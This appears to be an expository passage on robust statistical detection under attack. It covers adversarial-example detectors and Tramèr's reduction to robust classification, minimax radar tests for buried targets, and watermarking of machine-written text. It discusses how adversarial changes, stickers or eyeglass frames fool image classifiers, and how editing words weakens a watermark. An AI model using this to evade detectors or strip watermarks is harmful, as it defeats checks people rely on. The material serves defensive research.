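If classifying altered inputs correctly is too hard, the analyst could try to detect and reject them instead. This is also a hypothesis test, with the null hypothesis that the input is unaltered. Many early detectors measured some feature of a network's response to an input and used a standard statistical test to check whether that feature looked normal.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten proposed detectors and found altered inputs much harder to detect than the detectors' designers had thought. Many of the detectors failed even against an adversary who didn't know about them. Altered inputs did not need to have the features that were supposed to reveal them.

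Most of the designers had measured their detectors' missed detection rates only on a small, fixed set of attacks and treated the results as the worst case, but an adversary who knows the test can choose a different attack.

Tramèr shows that detection cannot be much easier than classification. In his definition, a detector either labels an input or rejects it. It succeeds on an input if it labels the original correctly and, for every change of size up to r, either rejects the altered input or still labels it correctly. Rejecting an unaltered input counts as an error, since otherwise a detector could succeed by rejecting everything.

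Any such detector can be converted into a classifier that succeeds on the same inputs for changes of up to r/2. If the detector labels the input, the classifier uses that label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches within r/2 for a point that the detector labels and uses that point's label. The search always succeeds when the detector is robust for the original input, because the original is within r/2 and the detector labels it. Any point found this way is at most r/2 + r/2 = r from the original, so the detector can't have given it a wrong label.

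The conversion also works in reverse. An analyst with a classifier that withstands changes of up to r/2 can build a detector by rejecting any input within r/2 of a point that the classifier labels differently. If the adversary moves an input by up to r, the midpoint between the original and altered inputs is within r/2 of both. The classifier labels that midpoint correctly, so if it mislabels the altered input, the detector rejects it.

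In the normal example with r = 0.5, the analyst can reject readings between −0.25 and 0.25 and classify the others by their sign. A reading from the alternative then leads to an error only if it starts below 0.25, which has probability 22.7%. This equals the lowest error rate for a classifier at r = 0.25 and is lower than the 30.9% without the option to reject. However, the analyst also rejects 12% of unaltered readings.

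The search can be intractable for a neural network, so in practice the conversion does not produce a usable classifier. But it needs no extra training data, which Tramèr argues makes it a useful check on published claims, because a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. He admits that nobody knows whether unlimited computation would help.

He applied the check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One detector for CIFAR-10, for example, had a claimed accuracy of 75% against changes of length 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at length 1.45, where the best one known reached 30%. Stronger attacks later broke several of the detectors.

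Some of these claims are still implausible despite progress since then. Another of the detectors had a claimed accuracy of 81% against changes of 20/255 per pixel value, which implies that a classifier could reach the same accuracy at 10/255. The best model in Bunzel's survey reaches only 75% at 8/255, even though smaller changes are easier to withstand.

Certified methods follow the predicted pattern closely. One certified detector had 37% accuracy for changes of up to 8/255, while a certified classifier had 39% for changes of up to 4/255. At twice those limits, the figures were 32% and 33%. This is the best evidence that the factor of two holds in practice, but it comes from only two systems.

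Tramèr's measure does not penalise a detector for rejecting altered inputs. That suits an analyst who can ask for another photograph or send the case to a person, but not one whose adversary wants to cause rejections, such as an intruder who floods a network monitor with alarms.

### Radar and rough ground

With images, we can compare a working system with a computed minimum. The simulated radar study by Fauß and colleagues only compares detectors with one another, but it applies Huber's clipped likelihood ratio to something close to a real engineering problem. In that study, minimax tests raised fewer false alarms than the ordinary test.

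A vehicle with an antenna array drives towards the nine targets, six buried 3 cm deep and three on the surface. The radar produces an image of 1,153 by 721 pixels, about 830,000 in all, and the detector tests each pixel separately. The null hypothesis is that the pixel shows only clutter, the echoes from rough ground. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the detector would mark more than 8,000 pixels by mistake.

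The analyst has two training images, one with only targets and one with only clutter. Of the two minimax tests, one is designed for 40% contamination, and the other uses a density band whose width comes from resampling the training images.

The band is wide where clutter is most common and very narrow for bright clutter, because the training image contained few bright clutter pixels. The test based on the band therefore still treats a very bright pixel as strong evidence of a target, even though rougher ground can produce bright clutter that the training image did not contain. The contamination test makes no assumption about where the unexpected pixels fall, which is probably why it raised the fewest false alarms. An uncertainty set built from training data can only protect against the kinds of variation in those data.

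A test can work at 40% contamination only if the total variation distance d between the target and clutter distributions is more than 0.67. No test works once the contamination level ε reaches d/(1 + d), because the two uncertainty sets then meet.

The evidence is limited. Fauß and colleagues tested only one arrangement of targets and judged the results by looking at the marked images. Their study does show that an analyst can use a minimax test in place of an ordinary one with little downside, but they gave no error rates, so we don't know how close either test came to the lowest possible error.

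### Watermarks in machine-written text

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a program adds to the text it writes, so that someone with a secret key can recognise the text later. The null hypothesis is that the text was written without the key. The adversary is anyone who edits the text before the analyst sees it.

In a simple version, the key gives every possible next word a random score between 0 and 1 at each position. Suppose there are always ten equally suitable words, and the program picks the one with the highest score. To a reader without the key, the choice looks random. The analyst uses the key to look up the score u of each word in the text. Under the null, all scores from 0 to 1 are equally likely. If the program wrote the text, u is the highest of ten random scores, so its density is 10u⁹.

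The likelihood ratio for one word is therefore 10u⁹, and the ordinary test adds the logarithms of these ratios. Each watermarked word contributes an average of 2 bits of evidence for the watermark. With 200 unedited words and a false alarm rate of 1%, the test almost never misses the watermark.

Now suppose an editor without the key replaces a share ε of the words. The scores of the new words are again equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and some will be very low. A score of 0.1 contributes −27 bits, enough to cancel 13 average watermarked words. The analyst can allow for this by using the distribution of edited text as the alternative. The likelihood ratio for a word is then

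ε + (1 − ε)·10u⁹,

which can't fall below ε. At ε = 0.8, a replaced word counts against the watermark by at most 0.32 bits. As in Huber's test, no single false observation can cancel much of the genuine evidence. There is no need to clip at the upper end, because the editor is not trying to make ordinary text look watermarked.

The table shows the approximate share of edited 200-word texts that each test detects at a false alarm rate of 1%.

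| Share of words replaced | Ordinary test | Test designed for the edits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 80% | 64% | over 99% |
| 90% | 17% | 65% |

These calculations assume an idealised text. Watermarks are harder to detect in real text because often only one word fits, and its score then carries no information about the watermark. If two words are suitable at each position and the editor replaces 70% of the text, the ordinary test detects the watermark 47% of the time and the other test 55%. The other test's advantage is much smaller here because each remaining watermarked word provides little evidence.

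Total variation distance limits every possible test. If the distance between edited watermarked text and ordinary text is d, a test with false alarm rate α detects at most α + d of the edited texts. With α = 1% and d = 0.1, for example, the limit is 11%. The distance depends on whether the tester has the key. In the ten-word example, d is zero for anyone without the key, because they can't distinguish the watermarked text from the program's ordinary output. For the analyst, who has the key, d is close to 1 before any edits.

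### Are the adversary's limits realistic?

The limits in these models are often chosen because they are easy to work with. A limit of 8/255 per pixel value keeps a change almost invisible, but many adversaries don't need to hide their changes from people. Kim and Kwon mention stickers that fool systems for reading stop signs and eyeglass frames that defeat face recognition. Both are visible and change a small part of the picture a great deal. On a CIFAR-10 picture, a sticker that turns ten pixels from black to white makes a change of length 5.5, about three times the longest change that the 8/255 limit allows.

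The theory can handle some of these attacks with a different rule for what the adversary may do. For instance, the linear program of Dai and colleagues needs only a list of the images that the adversary can turn each image into. Tramèr's conversion is less flexible because it needs a true distance, and the usual measure of a sticker's size, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, is not one.

A limit can also allow more than is possible. One of the detectors that Tramèr reviewed claimed at least 74% accuracy on MNIST against changes of length 8.9, which is much more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. The adversary could therefore often just replace one digit with another. No detector can withstand that, so the claimed accuracy must have been measured against a weak attack.

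For the watermark, random contamination is a fairly good model of an editor who doesn't have the key, because that editor can't tell which words carry the most evidence. The model's weak point is its limit on the number of changed words, because a real editor is limited by the need to preserve the meaning, and the number of changed words is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. In the radar study, only the terrain was unexpected, but someone hiding a mine could also choose its location and depth to evade the detector.

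The models also assume that the adversary attacks every input. When most inputs are honest, a robust model can make more mistakes than an ordinary one, and Bunzel's figures allow a rough estimate of this effect. The most robust CIFAR-10 model is wrong on 6.4% of unaltered images, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary model. Part of that difference comes from the design of the networks, since robust models are on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or a similar design, but 12 points less accurate than the best ordinary model. If every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and all mistakes are equally serious, the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only when the adversary attacks more than about 7% of the images.
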